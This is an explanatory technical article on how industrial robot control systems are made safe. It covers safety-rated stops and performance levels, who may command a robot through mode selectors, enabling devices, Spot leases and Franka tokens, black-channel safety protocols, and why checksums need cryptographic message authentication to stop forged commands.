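# Safety-rated control over who may command a robot's actuators

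## How a robot's control system is made safe

A factory robot is typically an arm with several motorised joints and a computer that coordinates them. Many of these arms move with enough speed and force to kill a person in their way. The control equipment therefore has to produce the intended motion and stop or restrain it when a person is at risk. Some control platforms also control which person, device or program may move the robot, check that commands are genuine, and cut or limit motor power when permission lapses.

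Engineers divide a robot's control system into two chains of hardware and software. The *command path* carries motion commands from their source to the motor drives. The *safety path* detects a hazard or a stop request, selects a response, and removes or limits motor power. Usually only the safety path is safety-rated, meaning that its makers designed and assessed it to reach a stated grade of reliability. The command path is usually much larger than the safety path. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the parts of a control system with no safety role as generally far more extensive, and as serving only normal operation.

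### From a key press to a turning joint

Suppose an operator presses a key on a teach pendant, the handheld panel for programming a robot, to move the gripper ten centimetres to the left. The pendant sends the request to the robot controller, which plans a path for the gripper, calculates the joint angles at each point along it, and sends each joint's servo drive a rapid stream of target positions. The drive compares each target with the reading from a position sensor on the motor, calculates the current needed to correct any difference, and switches its power transistors to push that current through the motor's windings. The current produces torque, which turns the joint, and the drive repeats the cycle with the sensor's new reading.

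A line in a stored program, a message from a computer in another building, or the output of a trained model could replace the key press. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the standard ISO 13849-1, defines a machine control system broadly enough to cover all of these, since its inputs may come from operators, parts of the machine or external equipment. The drive's loop turns a target into torque in the same way regardless of who sent it, why they sent it, or whether it is reasonable or disastrous.

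The chain that commands a robot's actuators can fail in many ways, such as a bug in the path planner, a corrupted number or a failed transistor. It is so large and so often modified that proving it will never fail is almost impossible. Designers usually accept that it can fail and add a smaller, simpler chain beside it that can cut power to the actuators.

### From a stop button to a dead motor

The safety path consists of detection, evaluation and reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional emergency stop that Siemens publishes as a reference design for its controllers. Detection starts when someone presses the red button, which opens two separate contacts. A fail-safe input module compares the two, so it can detect a contact that sticks closed. Evaluation happens in a fail-safe programmable logic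 controller (PLC), an industrial computer that checks itself for faults. It runs the safety program and switches its output off. In the reaction stage, two contactors, which are heavy relays in line with the motor supply, open and cut the power. Either one would be enough, and the controller monitors both to detect a welded contact.

After a stop, the machine must not restart by itself. In a test cell that Ding and colleagues built around a humanoid robot, the stop latches. Before motion can resume, an operator has to clear the light curtain or release the button, and then acknowledge the event.

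Ordinary software often runs alongside safety software, sometimes on the same PLC, so the boundary between them needs rules. Hauke and colleagues give two. Ordinary code must never overwrite a safety-related variable or output, and programmers must never combine a safety signal with an ordinary one using a logical OR. With an OR, an ordinary program would keep the motor powered if it held its own signal on after the safety program had switched the safety signal off.

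Stopping also takes time, most of it mechanical. In the humanoid cell, according to Ding and colleagues, the light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module adds 4 to 10, the PLC 15 to 40, the radio link normally 30 to 39, and the robot's receiver 5 to 20. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but the total is nearer 1.3 seconds if the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds its watchdog timer allows. Another standard, ISO 13855, converts this delay into a distance using an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed a person covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the light curtain has to stand at least that far from the hazard, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams.

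### Safety functions, safe states and stop categories

A *safety function* is a defined protective action whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Examples include stopping the arm when a guard door opens, holding the arm below a set speed while a technician works beside it, and preventing an unexpected start while someone is inside the fence. A function whose failure would only ruin the workpiece is not a safety function.

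The *safe state* is the condition that the machine must reach when a safety function acts. For most arms this is a standstill with no power at the motors, which takes no energy or computation to maintain. A vertical axis without power drops unless a brake holds it. A walking robot without power falls over, so its safe state is standing upright with the power on. Ding and colleagues found no established failure figures for the balancing software needed to keep it upright.

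IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** removes power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Modern servo drives have built-in functions that Hauke and colleagues map to the stop categories. Safe torque off (STO), which prevents the motor from producing torque, gives a category 0 stop. Safe stop 1 gives a category 1 stop by slowing the motor and then applying STO. Safe stop 2 gives a category 2 stop by slowing the motor and then monitoring whether it stays still.

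A Category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but the arm may coast. A Category 1 stop will often bring a fast arm to rest sooner, but it relies on the drive for a moment longer. The drive can either monitor the slowdown or cut torque after a fixed time. With a fixed time, a faulty drive could keep accelerating the arm until the timer runs out. A Category 2 stop suits a robot that has to hold a position or restart quickly. Because the motor still has power, safety-rated monitoring of the standstill has to continue throughout the stop.

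### How reliable a safety function has to be

A risk assessment determines the grade of a safety function. Designers first estimate the risk as if the machine had no protection. They then reduce it in a fixed order: they change the machine to remove hazards, add safeguards against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. A safeguard needs a grade only if it depends on the control system, so a steel fence doesn't need one.

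ISO 13849-1 uses the *performance level* (PL), which runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). Other standards use the *safety integrity level* (SIL), of which machinery uses 1 to 3. ISO 13849-1 offers a decision tree for finding the required PL, which Hauke and colleagues explain in detail. The tree branches on whether the likely injury is reversible or is permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed rarely and briefly or often, and whether a person could realistically get out of the way. Exposure counts as often if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or lasts for over a twentieth of the operating time.

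If a robot arm can crush a skull and moves too fast to dodge, and a technician enters its cell once a shift for a few minutes, the decision tree leads to performance level (PL) d. If the technician reaches in every five minutes instead, it leads to PL e. If exposure stays rare and the arm moves slowly enough to avoid, it leads to PL c. The designer may drop one level where good evidence, such as the accident history of similar machines, shows that a hazardous event is improbable.

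These are judgements, and ISO concedes that any such method gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. The robot standard, ISO 10218, leaves less to the designer's judgement. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the old editions required PL d for every safety function, with one particular circuit structure, while the 2025 edition of Part 2 lists the usual safety functions with a default level for each. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers, and for the reduced-speed function, which must hold the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1, because it is a back-up to the safeguards and does nothing until somebody presses it. A designer who wants to depart from the defaults has to carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

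Whether a design reaches its grade depends on four properties that can be put into numbers or classes:

- **Category** (a different thing from the stop category) describes how the circuit behaves when a part fails. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds periodic self-tests to a single channel. Categories 3 and 4 keep working after any single fault, and category 4 also withstands a build-up of undetected faults.
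- **Mean time to dangerous failure** (MTTFD) measures how long a channel lasts, on average, before it fails in a way that could defeat the function.
- **Diagnostic coverage** (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect.
- **Common-cause failure** (CCF) is the failure of both channels from one cause, such as overheating or contamination. Designers score their countermeasures out of 100 and need at least 65.

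The two contactors in the Siemens design show how these factors work together. Good components (a long MTTFD) make a welded contact rare. With the two-channel structure, if one contactor welds, the other can still cut the power. Monitoring (diagnostic coverage) detects the first weld, which could otherwise go unnoticed for years until the second contactor welded too. A single surge that welded both contactors at once would defeat all these measures, so common causes are scored separately. Structure also limits the achievable performance level. Hauke and colleagues give PL b as the maximum for category B and PL c as the maximum for category 1, whatever the quality of the parts.

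### What the failure rates mean

These properties combine into the *average probability of a dangerous failure per hour*, or PFHD (the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 writes PFH). A dangerous failure here is one that leaves the safety function unable to act. It can hurt someone only if the function is needed before someone repairs it.

| PL | PFHD, per hour | Corresponding SIL | At the band's upper limit, one dangerous failure in |
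|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.14 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11.4 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

The last column is for one machine that runs around the clock. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between PL d and PL e, is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years. This is a rate, not a life expectancy, since the simplified calculation assumes that the equipment stays in service for 20 years. A thousand machines at 10⁻⁷ will together have one dangerous failure about every 1.14 years, and a thousand at 10⁻⁶, the weak end of PL d, will have one about every six weeks.

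The failure rates of the parts in a chain add up. For the Siemens emergency stop, Ding and colleagues cite 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ for detection, 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the contactors. The total, about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, is better than the top grade, e, requires. About two thirds of it comes from the evaluation electronics.

Because failure rates add, the way a safety function is defined affects its performance level. Hauke and colleagues use the example of a guard door whose opening stops five drives. If each drive contributed 2 × 10⁻⁸ (an invented figure), the five would use up the whole allowance for PL e, leaving nothing for the door switch. If only two of the drives can hurt a person standing at that door, the designer may define the function around those two, which lowers the sum. This is legitimate as long as the risk assessment shows that the other three can't reach anyone.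 A performance level therefore applies to one safety function, not to a whole robot.

### What the failure rates leave out

PFHD covers random hardware faults, in which parts wear out or break at unpredictable moments. It doesn't cover *systematic failures*, which come from mistakes in the design, such as a wrong specification, an undersized component or a software bug. A second channel may not prevent these. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a two-channel circuit with two standard PLCs, where an overvoltage in the supply can make both fail.

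Nobody can credibly estimate how many failures per hour design mistakes will cause, so the standards address these mistakes through rules for the development process. Developers must write down what each safety function has to do before they build it, and preferably have someone outside the project check that document. They must then test the software module by module and as a whole, and validate the finished system against the original requirements. These demands grow stricter as the required PL rises. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures are worthless if the fundamentals are wrong.

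Neither half of this scheme covers attackers. ISO states that ISO 13849-1 gives no specific measures for physical or cyber security, although security problems can affect safety functions, and it refers readers to other documents. Robot makers' security duties therefore come from elsewhere. The statistics would not help against an attacker anyway, because random faults strike one machine at a time, while someone who finds a flaw can exploit it on every machine that has it, whenever they choose.

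The PFHD also doesn't account for bad decisions. If an arm tips the wrong chemical into a vat while moving at a permitted speed inside its permitted space, with nobody near, every safety function has worked and the PFHD is unchanged.

### Which standard does what

ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine. IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety in all industries, and it introduced the SIL scale. IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery and keeps the SILs. ISO 13849 also applies to machinery but uses performance levels, and it includes hydraulic and pneumatic controls. A machine builder may use either. ISO 10218 applies all this to industrial robots. *Updated ISO 10218* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025) explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into working cells. *Robotics* (ISO, 2025) says that Part 1 treats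 the bare robot as an incomplete machine. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from the general ones, the particular standard takes precedence. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover.

### When a learned policy gives the commands

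All these standards were developed around robots that repeat a written and tested program. A *learned policy* is a trained model that turns sensor data and instructions into robot actions. Developers adjust its parameters using recorded demonstrations or trial and error until it behaves well enough. It might take in camera images, joint positions and a sentence such as "put the cup in the sink", and output the next few target positions for the arm. An engineer can read a stored program line by line and watch it run through every movement it will ever make. A policy has no fixed set of movements to check, and it may encounter a scene unlike anything in its training.

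The policy usually replaces the operator's key press at the start of the command path, and the controller and drives treat its targets like any others. This leaves three questions: who may command the robot, how far it may move, and whether the action is a good one. Security measures and safety functions both control who may command it. One such safety function is the enabling switch that a technician must hold while working beside the arm. Safety-rated stops and limits govern how far the robot may move. Performance levels apply mainly to these stops and limits, and they do not measure whether the action is a good one.

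## Who may command the robot

*Command authority* is the right to command a robot's motion, and only one source should hold it at a time. A robot is often connected to several sources at once, such as a pendant and a server. If the controller accepted commands from all of them, the server could start the arm while a technician had a hand in the gripper.

Robot standards limit who may command a robot by using control stations, mode selectors and hand-held switches. Robot makers add software rights, which they call leases, tokens or mastership. The switches and selectors are normally safety-rated, but the software rights normally are not.

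### Local and remote control

Under *local control*, a person commands the robot from a station at the cell. Under *remote control*, the commands come from somewhere else, such as a control room or a fleet server (a computer that assigns jobs to many robots). Local control takes priority because someone at the cell can see whether a colleague is leaning over the arm, which a server usually can't detect. Once a technician has selected local control, no remote source may start the robot or switch it back to remote control.

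*Single point of control* is the rule that only one station can start motion at any moment. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1:2025) lists it among the safety functions, along with the restart interlock and the enabling function. Part 2 applies the rule to whole cells, where several robots and conveyors may each have their own panel. Its clause 5.3.5 covers local control, remote control and single point of control. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the industrial switch manufacturer IDEC, lists this clause among the additions in the new edition.

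The single-point-of-control rule is mainly about starting. A table in the European edition of ISO's Part 2 matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the EU Machinery Directive. It lists two clauses for the requirement on starting, the restart interlock and single point of control, and other clauses for the requirements on stopping.

ISO defines a control station as an enclosure with one or more devices for activating or deactivating functions. The definition excludes hand-held units that can only display parameters, such as a tablet that only shows joint temperatures. Adding a jog button (a button that moves the robot while someone presses it) would make the tablet a control station, and so another device that could take command of the robot.

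### Operating modes

The operating mode determines which station the controller accepts commands from. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes three modes. In manual or teach mode, a person moves the robot from the pendant, often while standing inside the fence. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while the safeguards keep people away. In remote mode, outside equipment selects and starts the programs.

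The standard calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, and each position must allow only one mode. According to ANSI, a manufacturer may instead restrict access by other means, such as access codes. A key gives stronger control because a technician who turns it to manual and pockets it has taken the only object that can switch the mode back, whereas everyone who has learned an access code still knows it.

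Some makers put the mode selector in software. Users of the Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm popular in robot-learning laboratories, switch between Programming and Execution modes with a toggle in a browser window, according to Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026). Equipment connected by fieldbus, an industrial network for machine controllers, can also switch the mode. In Programming mode, external programs can't move the arm through the Franka Control Interface, the usual route for a learned policy. This protects a person who is teaching the arm by hand, as long as nobody switches the mode over the network.

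Mode selection transfers authority from one station to another, after which the displaced station can no longer start anything. This function is usually safety-rated. RobCo, a maker of modular robot arms, includes it among the six safety functions in its *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*. The list omits single point of control, which ISO treats as a safety function. A buyer therefore has to check whether a product's single point of control has a performance level.

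### The three-position enabling device

A technician who works next to a powered arm holds an *enabling device*, a spring-loaded switch on the pendant or on a separate grip. It has three positions:

- Released, it prevents motion.
- Pressed halfway, it permits motion, but nothing moves until the technician also gives a command, for example by holding down a jog key.
- Pressed fully, it prevents motion again.

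The switch has a fully pressed position because some frightened people let go of what they are holding and others clench it. Either reaction stops the arm. After a full press, the technician has to release the switch completely before the middle position works again. Otherwise the arm could start moving as a clenched hand relaxed.

On its older Panda arm, Franka built an enabling button into the grip near the robot's hand. Pressing it halfway lets the user guide the arm, and pressing it fully makes the arm immovable. On the Research 3, the technician can also plug a separate enabling device into a dedicated port. According to Franka Robotics, the technician jogs a joint by holding this device in one hand and clicking a plus or minus button in the browser with the other. The device controls whether the arm may move but does not check where it is going, and the manual warns that jogging can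 still drive the arm into itself.

Anyone who picks up the enabling device can use it. The device does not take authority away from anyone, because it only permits motion that another control must command. Both ISO and RobCo classify the enabling function as a safety function.

### Deliberate restart

The *restart interlock* is the safety function that keeps a robot from restarting by itself after a stop. Its reset button belongs outside the danger zone, with a clear view into the zone, because someone may still be inside when the gate closes. Pressing the button only makes the controller ready to accept a start command, and the robot doesn't move until that separate command is given.

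Designers can leave out the manual reset where nobody could stand in the danger zone undetected, for example where a floor scanner covers the whole zone. RobCo offers a stop with an optional automatic reset as a separate safety function. With automatic reset, a person who steps out of the scanner's view removes the last thing preventing the robot from moving, even if they don't mean to.

### Leases on Boston Dynamics' Spot

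Spot is a four-legged robot that customers can program. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a *lease* as ownership of the robot for the purpose of commanding it. Any client (a tablet or a program) can acquire the lease if no other client holds it. The client must keep sending signals to retain the lease and should return it when finished. Programs that only read camera images or the robot's state don't need a lease.

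Spot enforces ownership by numbering the leases. If the operator's tablet holds lease 5 and a program takes control, the program receives lease 6 and attaches it to every command. When the operator next touches the joystick, the tablet sends a command with lease 5, and Spot rejects it as out of date. The tablet and its radio link may still be working, so Boston Dynamics gives programmers a specific error that lets the software tell a lost lease from a lost connection.

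A lease holder can also delegate control. The program with lease 6 may pass a sub-lease, written [6, 1], to Spot's navigation software, which passes a further sub-lease to the service that moves the legs. Spot compares the numbers from left to right, so [6, 1] beats [5, 13]. Taking the main lease from the program therefore disables everything it had delegated to. Leases can also cover just the arm, the gripper or the legs, so two programs can control different parts of the robot at the same time.

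If a lease holder stops communicating for too long, its lease becomes stale and another client may acquire it. If no other client does, the lease becomes valid again as soon as the holder resumes communication. So a program can lose its network connection, reconnect and continue as the owner without anyone's approval. A restart interlock would require a person to act before the program could continue.

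A client can also take a lease by force. Boston Dynamics advises programmers to reserve this for a human who knows what they are taking control from, but a program can make the same call. DroneDeploy, which sells software for drones and ground robots, has an agent for Spot whose ordinary command for acquiring the lease takes it by force if another client holds it. The previous holder detects the loss when Spot rejects its next command.

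Boston Dynamics presents leases as a way to prevent accidental commands from disturbing the current owner's work, and claims no performance level for them. Leases should count as part of the command path.

### Control tokens on the Franka Research 3

Franka's single point of control is a software token. Only the user who holds it can unlock the joints, run a task or change the settings. Franka Robotics says the function exists to comply with safety and regulatory standards, but its description of the token includes no performance level.

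When the token is free, a user takes it by accepting a dialog after logging in. When somebody else has it, the user can send a request, which the holder grants or refuses. A user standing at the robot can instead choose to enforce control, and then has 30 seconds by default to press a button on the arm. The holder receives a notice and, according to the manual, can still confirm or deny the takeover during that time. Logging out releases the token.

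The button press matters because it is hard to do remotely. A program can request the token through panda_py, an open-source Python library for controlling Franka arms, which also has an option to force the request. Even then, someone has to press the button on the robot to prove physical access. On older versions of Franka's software, the request function does nothing but still reports success, so a script written for both old and new versions can't treat that result as proof of exclusive control.

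Franka gives less protection to a controller that holds the token over a fieldbus. A person who takes control through the browser gets the token at once, without an approval request. This favours people over machines, which suits a laboratory, but on a production line a colleague in an office could take the arm from the line's controller mid-task.

ABB's industrial robots have a comparable right called *mastership*, which a client program must hold before it can change the robot's programs or settings. Like leases and tokens, it determines which client may act, and it does not replace the mode selector or the enabling device.

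### A technician enters the cell

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes behind a fence. A fleet server holds command authority and has delegated it to a learned policy, which runs on a computer beside the cell and sends new target positions several times a second. The gripper jams, and a technician arrives with a pendant.

1. While the arm is running, the policy's commands count. The server can withdraw the authority it delegated. The controller ignores the pendant's jog keys, but the pendant's emergency stop already works.
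2. The technician opens the gate, and the gate switch triggers a protective stop. Nobody's commands count now. The policy still holds its authority in software and may go on sending targets, but the safety path keeps the arm still.
3. The technician turns the mode key to manual and removes it. Authority passes to the pendant. The server and the policy can neither start the arm nor change the mode.
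4. Inside the fence, the technician holds the enabling device halfway and presses a jog key. The pendant's commands count for as long as both stay pressed, and the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The enabling device has taken over from the open gate as the technician's protection.
5. A colleague outside notices a cable caught in the arm and hits the emergency stop. The arm stops, although the colleague has no command authority at all.
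6. The technician frees the cable and the gripper, leaves the cell, closes the gate, releases the emergency stop, turns the key back to automatic and presses reset. Still nobody's commands move the arm.
7. The technician hands control back to the server and gives the start command. The server delegates to the policy again, and the policy's commands count once more.

Step 4 is the most dangerous. The technician is within reach of the arm and is deliberately permitting motion, and the enabling device doesn't detect whose command the arm is following. If a controller fault let the policy's targets through, the arm would follow them, and only the speed limit and a quick release of the switch would protect the technician. This is a good reason to make single point of control a safety function rather than leave it to a software token.

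At step 7, the policy may still have queued targets that it calculated from camera images taken before the jam, and the boxes have moved since then. If the server issues a new lease with a higher number, as Spot's does, the controller can reject commands that carry the old one. If the old lease simply becomes valid again, the controller can't reject them on that basis, so the policy's own software has to discard the old targets.

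### Why anyone may stop the robot

Control systems start a robot only when every condition is met and stop it if any one fails, because a needless start can maim someone and a needless stop usually only reduces production. On the Research 3, a user needs the token to unlock the joints but not to lock the brakes or stop a task. The arm described in Standard Bots' *Safety* stops if someone presses the button on its control box or any external emergency-stop input triggers.

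Spot has a software version of the same arrangement. Its owner registers one or more *endpoints*, which are programs or devices that must regularly report to the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* explains that all of them must be reporting before the motors can have power. If one stops reporting or signals a stop, the robot turns the motors off. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* provides a small endpoint program with an on-screen red stop button. A safety observer can run it on a laptop while somebody else drives.

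According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, customers have been able to operate Spot without the E-Stop service since software version 3.3. Up to version 3.2, the motors would not take power without it. Spot also has a physical button at the rear of its body that makes it cut power to its motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

Each additional party that can stop the robot also makes unwanted stops more likely. If five endpoints each lose contact 0.1 per cent of the time, independently, all five are reporting for only 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent, of the time, and the robot is without power for about seven minutes a day. A malicious person also gains an easy way to halt production. Stopping can itself cause harm, and Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops when its motors suddenly lose power. These drawbacks are usually acceptable for a fixed arm behind a fence, but they matter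 more for a robot that can fall on someone.

### What command authority does not identify

All these mechanisms grant authority to a device, an account or a program. Anyone holding a pendant or a mode key can use it. Pressing the button on the Franka arm proves that somebody is standing next to the robot but does not identify them. Franka Robotics recommends a named profile for each user so that the system can show newcomers who is in control, which implies that a laboratory can also run the robot from one shared account. A fieldbus connection has the same rights as a human operator. Spot's leases record the names of the clients that have held them, which Boston Dynamics describes as a debugging aid.

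A script that takes the Franka token through panda_py does so under the username it was given. Another user who checks who is in control sees that name whether a person is typing or a learned policy is running overnight. Cryptography can prove which account or device sent a command, but not who or what was using it.

None of these mechanisms checks the reason for a command. A technician might jog the arm to clear a jam or to damage a colleague's experiment, and the pendant sends the same message in both cases. A policy with a valid lease might lower the gripper because it has recognised the right box or because it has mistaken a folded jacket for a box, and the controller carries out the command either way.

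## Proving that a command is genuine

Noise from a welding gun might flip a bit in a message to a motor drive, or a congested network might deliver the message late. An attacker on the same network might also alter a message or forge one that looks exactly like it came from the controller. Much industrial equipment has safety protocols that protect against accidental errors but lacks the cryptography that protects against an attacker.

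### The black channel

Stop signals often travel over the same network as ordinary traffic. Designers usually treat that network as a *black channel*. They assume it can lose, delay or garble any message, and leave all error detection to safety-rated software in the devices at its ends. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the industrial communication standard OPC UA, notes that the network itself then needs no functional-safety assessment. The less common alternative, a *white channel*, requires assessing every switch and cable on the network.

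Robot standards adopted this approach only recently. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an engineer who sat on the ISO 10218 committee writes that the old edition did not cover sending safety data over a network. The 2025 edition focuses on black channels. It allows different requirements for the robot's internal network, which links the controller to the joints, and for external networks, such as the link to a PLC. The engineer thinks white channels may suit the internal network better because its timing is so tight.

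PROFIsafe, the safety protocol for PROFIBUS and PROFINET factory networks, shows how a black channel works. Suppose a safety PLC uses it to tell a drive many times a second whether the motor may produce torque. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes a short message with up to 12 bytes of safety data, a control byte and a 3-byte checksum. A longer format carries up to 123 bytes of data with a 4-byte checksum. If the data are all zeros, the drive must go to its safe state.

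Four measures protect the message:

- **Sequence number.** The PLC and the drive each keep a 24-bit counter, so the drive can detect a missing, repeated or out-of-order message. A single alternating bit would have been enough if network switches didn't store messages and sometimes release them later.
- **Connection identifier.** The two devices share a codename that is unique on the network. The drive compares it with a value set on the drive itself, for example with a small switch.
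- **Watchdog time.** The drive restarts a timer whenever a valid message with a new number arrives. If the timer runs out, the drive goes to its safe state. An engineer sets the time in milliseconds when configuring the system.
- **Checksum.** The PLC calculates a number from the message and attaches it. The drive repeats the calculation and compares the results.

PROFIsafe never transmits the counter or the codename. Each device includes its own copies in the checksum calculation, so if the copies differ, the checksums differ and the drive rejects the message.

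IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the current consolidated version of IEC 61784-3, lists eight errors that a safety protocol must handle. The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* matches these errors to the measures in its own protocol, OPC UA Safety. Those measures are close equivalents of PROFIsafe's four.

| Error | Example in a robot cell | Measures that detect it |
|---|---|---|
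| Corruption | Noise changes "stop" to "run" | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A switch delivers an old "run" message again | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Incorrect sequence | "Stop" and an earlier "run" arrive in reverse order | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Unacceptable delay | "Stop" arrives half a second late | Watchdog |
| Insertion | A stray message appears between two expected ones | Sequence number |
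| Masquerade | An ordinary message happens to look like a safety message | Sequence number, identifier, checksum |
| Addressing | Arm 2 receives a message for arm 1 | Identifier |

Some of the vocabulary is misleading. PROFIBUS describes "masquerade" as an ordinary message that reaches a safety device by mistake, although the word suggests an impostor. IEC 61784-3 calls the identifier check "connection authentication", even though any device on the network could copy the identifier.

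Protocols differ in how they react to a failed check. An OPC UA Safety receiver discards the message and sends another request. If errors become too frequent, it instead gives the safety program fail-safe values in place of real ones. Safety over EtherCAT, the equivalent for another common factory network, is stricter. According to Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, an error puts the device into a safe state until the safety controller re-establishes the connection. PROFIsafe can also require an operator to acknowledge the fault before the machine resumes.

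### How often a checksum misses an error

The checksum in these protocols is a *cyclic redundancy check* (CRC), which is calculated like the remainder in long division. Suppose the message is the number 1234 and both devices have agreed to divide by 97. The remainder is 70, so the sender transmits 1234 and 70. If noise turns 1234 into 1284, the receiver calculates a remainder of 23, which doesn't match the 70 it received, so it discards the message.

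A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the message's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x). For a 32-bit checksum, the sender divides M(x) · x³² by a fixed polynomial G(x), using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and the remainder is the checksum. If noise replaced the whole message with random bits, the checksum would match by chance about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) times.

Real noise usually changes only a few bits, and some polynomials miss certain patterns of changes more often than expected by chance. Designers therefore test the polynomial at every message length they plan to allow. For OPC UA Safety, the OPC Foundation's *9.3.1 Probabilistic considerations (informative)* gives a worst-case probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the check misses a corrupted message, or one in 2.5 billion. At some lengths the protocol doesn't support, the same check would miss corrupted messages several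 orders of magnitude more often.

Multiplying this probability by the number of corrupted messages per hour gives a failure rate. If one message an hour were corrupted, the receiver would accept corrupted messages at a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. PROFIBUS allows its own protocol 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 1 per cent of the total for a SIL 3 safety function. If a noisy radio link corrupted a thousand messages an hour, the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, four times the limit for the entire function. This is why OPC UA Safety makes a safety function practically unusable if errors occur more than once in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the SIL.

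### Why a checksum does not stop a forger

All these figures, including the odds of one in 4.3 billion, assume that messages go wrong by accident. Someone who wants the receiver to accept 1284 in the example above can divide by 97 and send the correct remainder, 23. A CRC is no harder to forge. Its polynomial is in a published specification, and neither the counter nor the codename is secret, so a forger can calculate the right value every time.

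In an older thesis, *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, Åkerberg showed that an attacker could take control of safety-critical devices on a network that used PROFIsafe. Firewalls might keep the attacker out, but there was no further defence behind them. Åkerberg proposed adding separate security modules to the protocol.

A SIL 3 rating for a safety protocol covers noise, faulty hardware and faulty software, but not forged messages. An earlier edition of OPC UA Safety states that the specification contains nothing to reduce the risk of malicious attacks, and the OPC Foundation's *4.4 Security policy* excludes security from the protocol's compliance tests. The current IEC 61784-3 refers readers to IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial security.

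### What cryptography adds

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The sender and receiver share the key. The sender calculates the tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. One widely used version, HMAC, relies on a hash function H, which turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

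HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here k is the key padded to a standard length, m is the message, and a and b are published constants. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Changing one bit of the message gives an unrelated tag. A forger who knows the formula, the constants and thousands of earlier messages with their tags still cannot calculate the tag for a new message without the key.

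CMAC is a MAC that uses a cipher such as AES instead of the hash function used in HMAC. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) gives typical tag lengths of 128 bits for CMAC and 256 for HMAC. Longer tags are harder for a forger without the key to guess. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every 32-bit tag would take about 50 days, and trying every 128-bit tag about 10²⁸ years.

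Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. A *digital signature* avoids this by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. Signatures take more computation than MACs, so systems commonly use them to establish identity at the start of a connection and then switch to MACs for the messages that follow.

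Rajashekaraiah, in *Robotic Security Use Cases and Implementation for a Secure Future*, describes how this could work inside a robot arm. The article comes from Analog Devices and promotes the company's security chips, but the sequence is a standard one:

1. Each joint and the robot controller contain a chip that protects a private key.
2. When the joint starts up, its processor has the chip check the signature on the joint's software before running it. This prevents altered software from using a genuine joint's identity.
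3. The joint and the controller prove their identities to each other with their private keys.
4. They exchange temporary public keys, and each calculates the same shared secret from them without ever sending it.
5. They use that secret to protect the messages that follow.

A valid tag doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker could record a genuine "run" message and resend it after the robot has stopped. The tag therefore has to cover a counter, a timestamp or a random number that the receiver has just supplied. A counter must not repeat under the same key. A 24-bit counter that advances a hundred times a second returns to its starting value after about 47 hours, so the devices would need a new key before then. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (2026) recommends keys that change over time, to prevent replay, and a separate key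 for each component. With separate keys, an attacker can't pass off a genuine reading from joint 2 as one from joint 3.

Keys also need replacing when a pendant goes missing or an employee with access leaves. This is manageable if every robot has its own key. If a manufacturer puts the same key in every robot it sells, anyone who extracts it from one can use it against all the others, and the manufacturer has to update the whole fleet to fix the problem.

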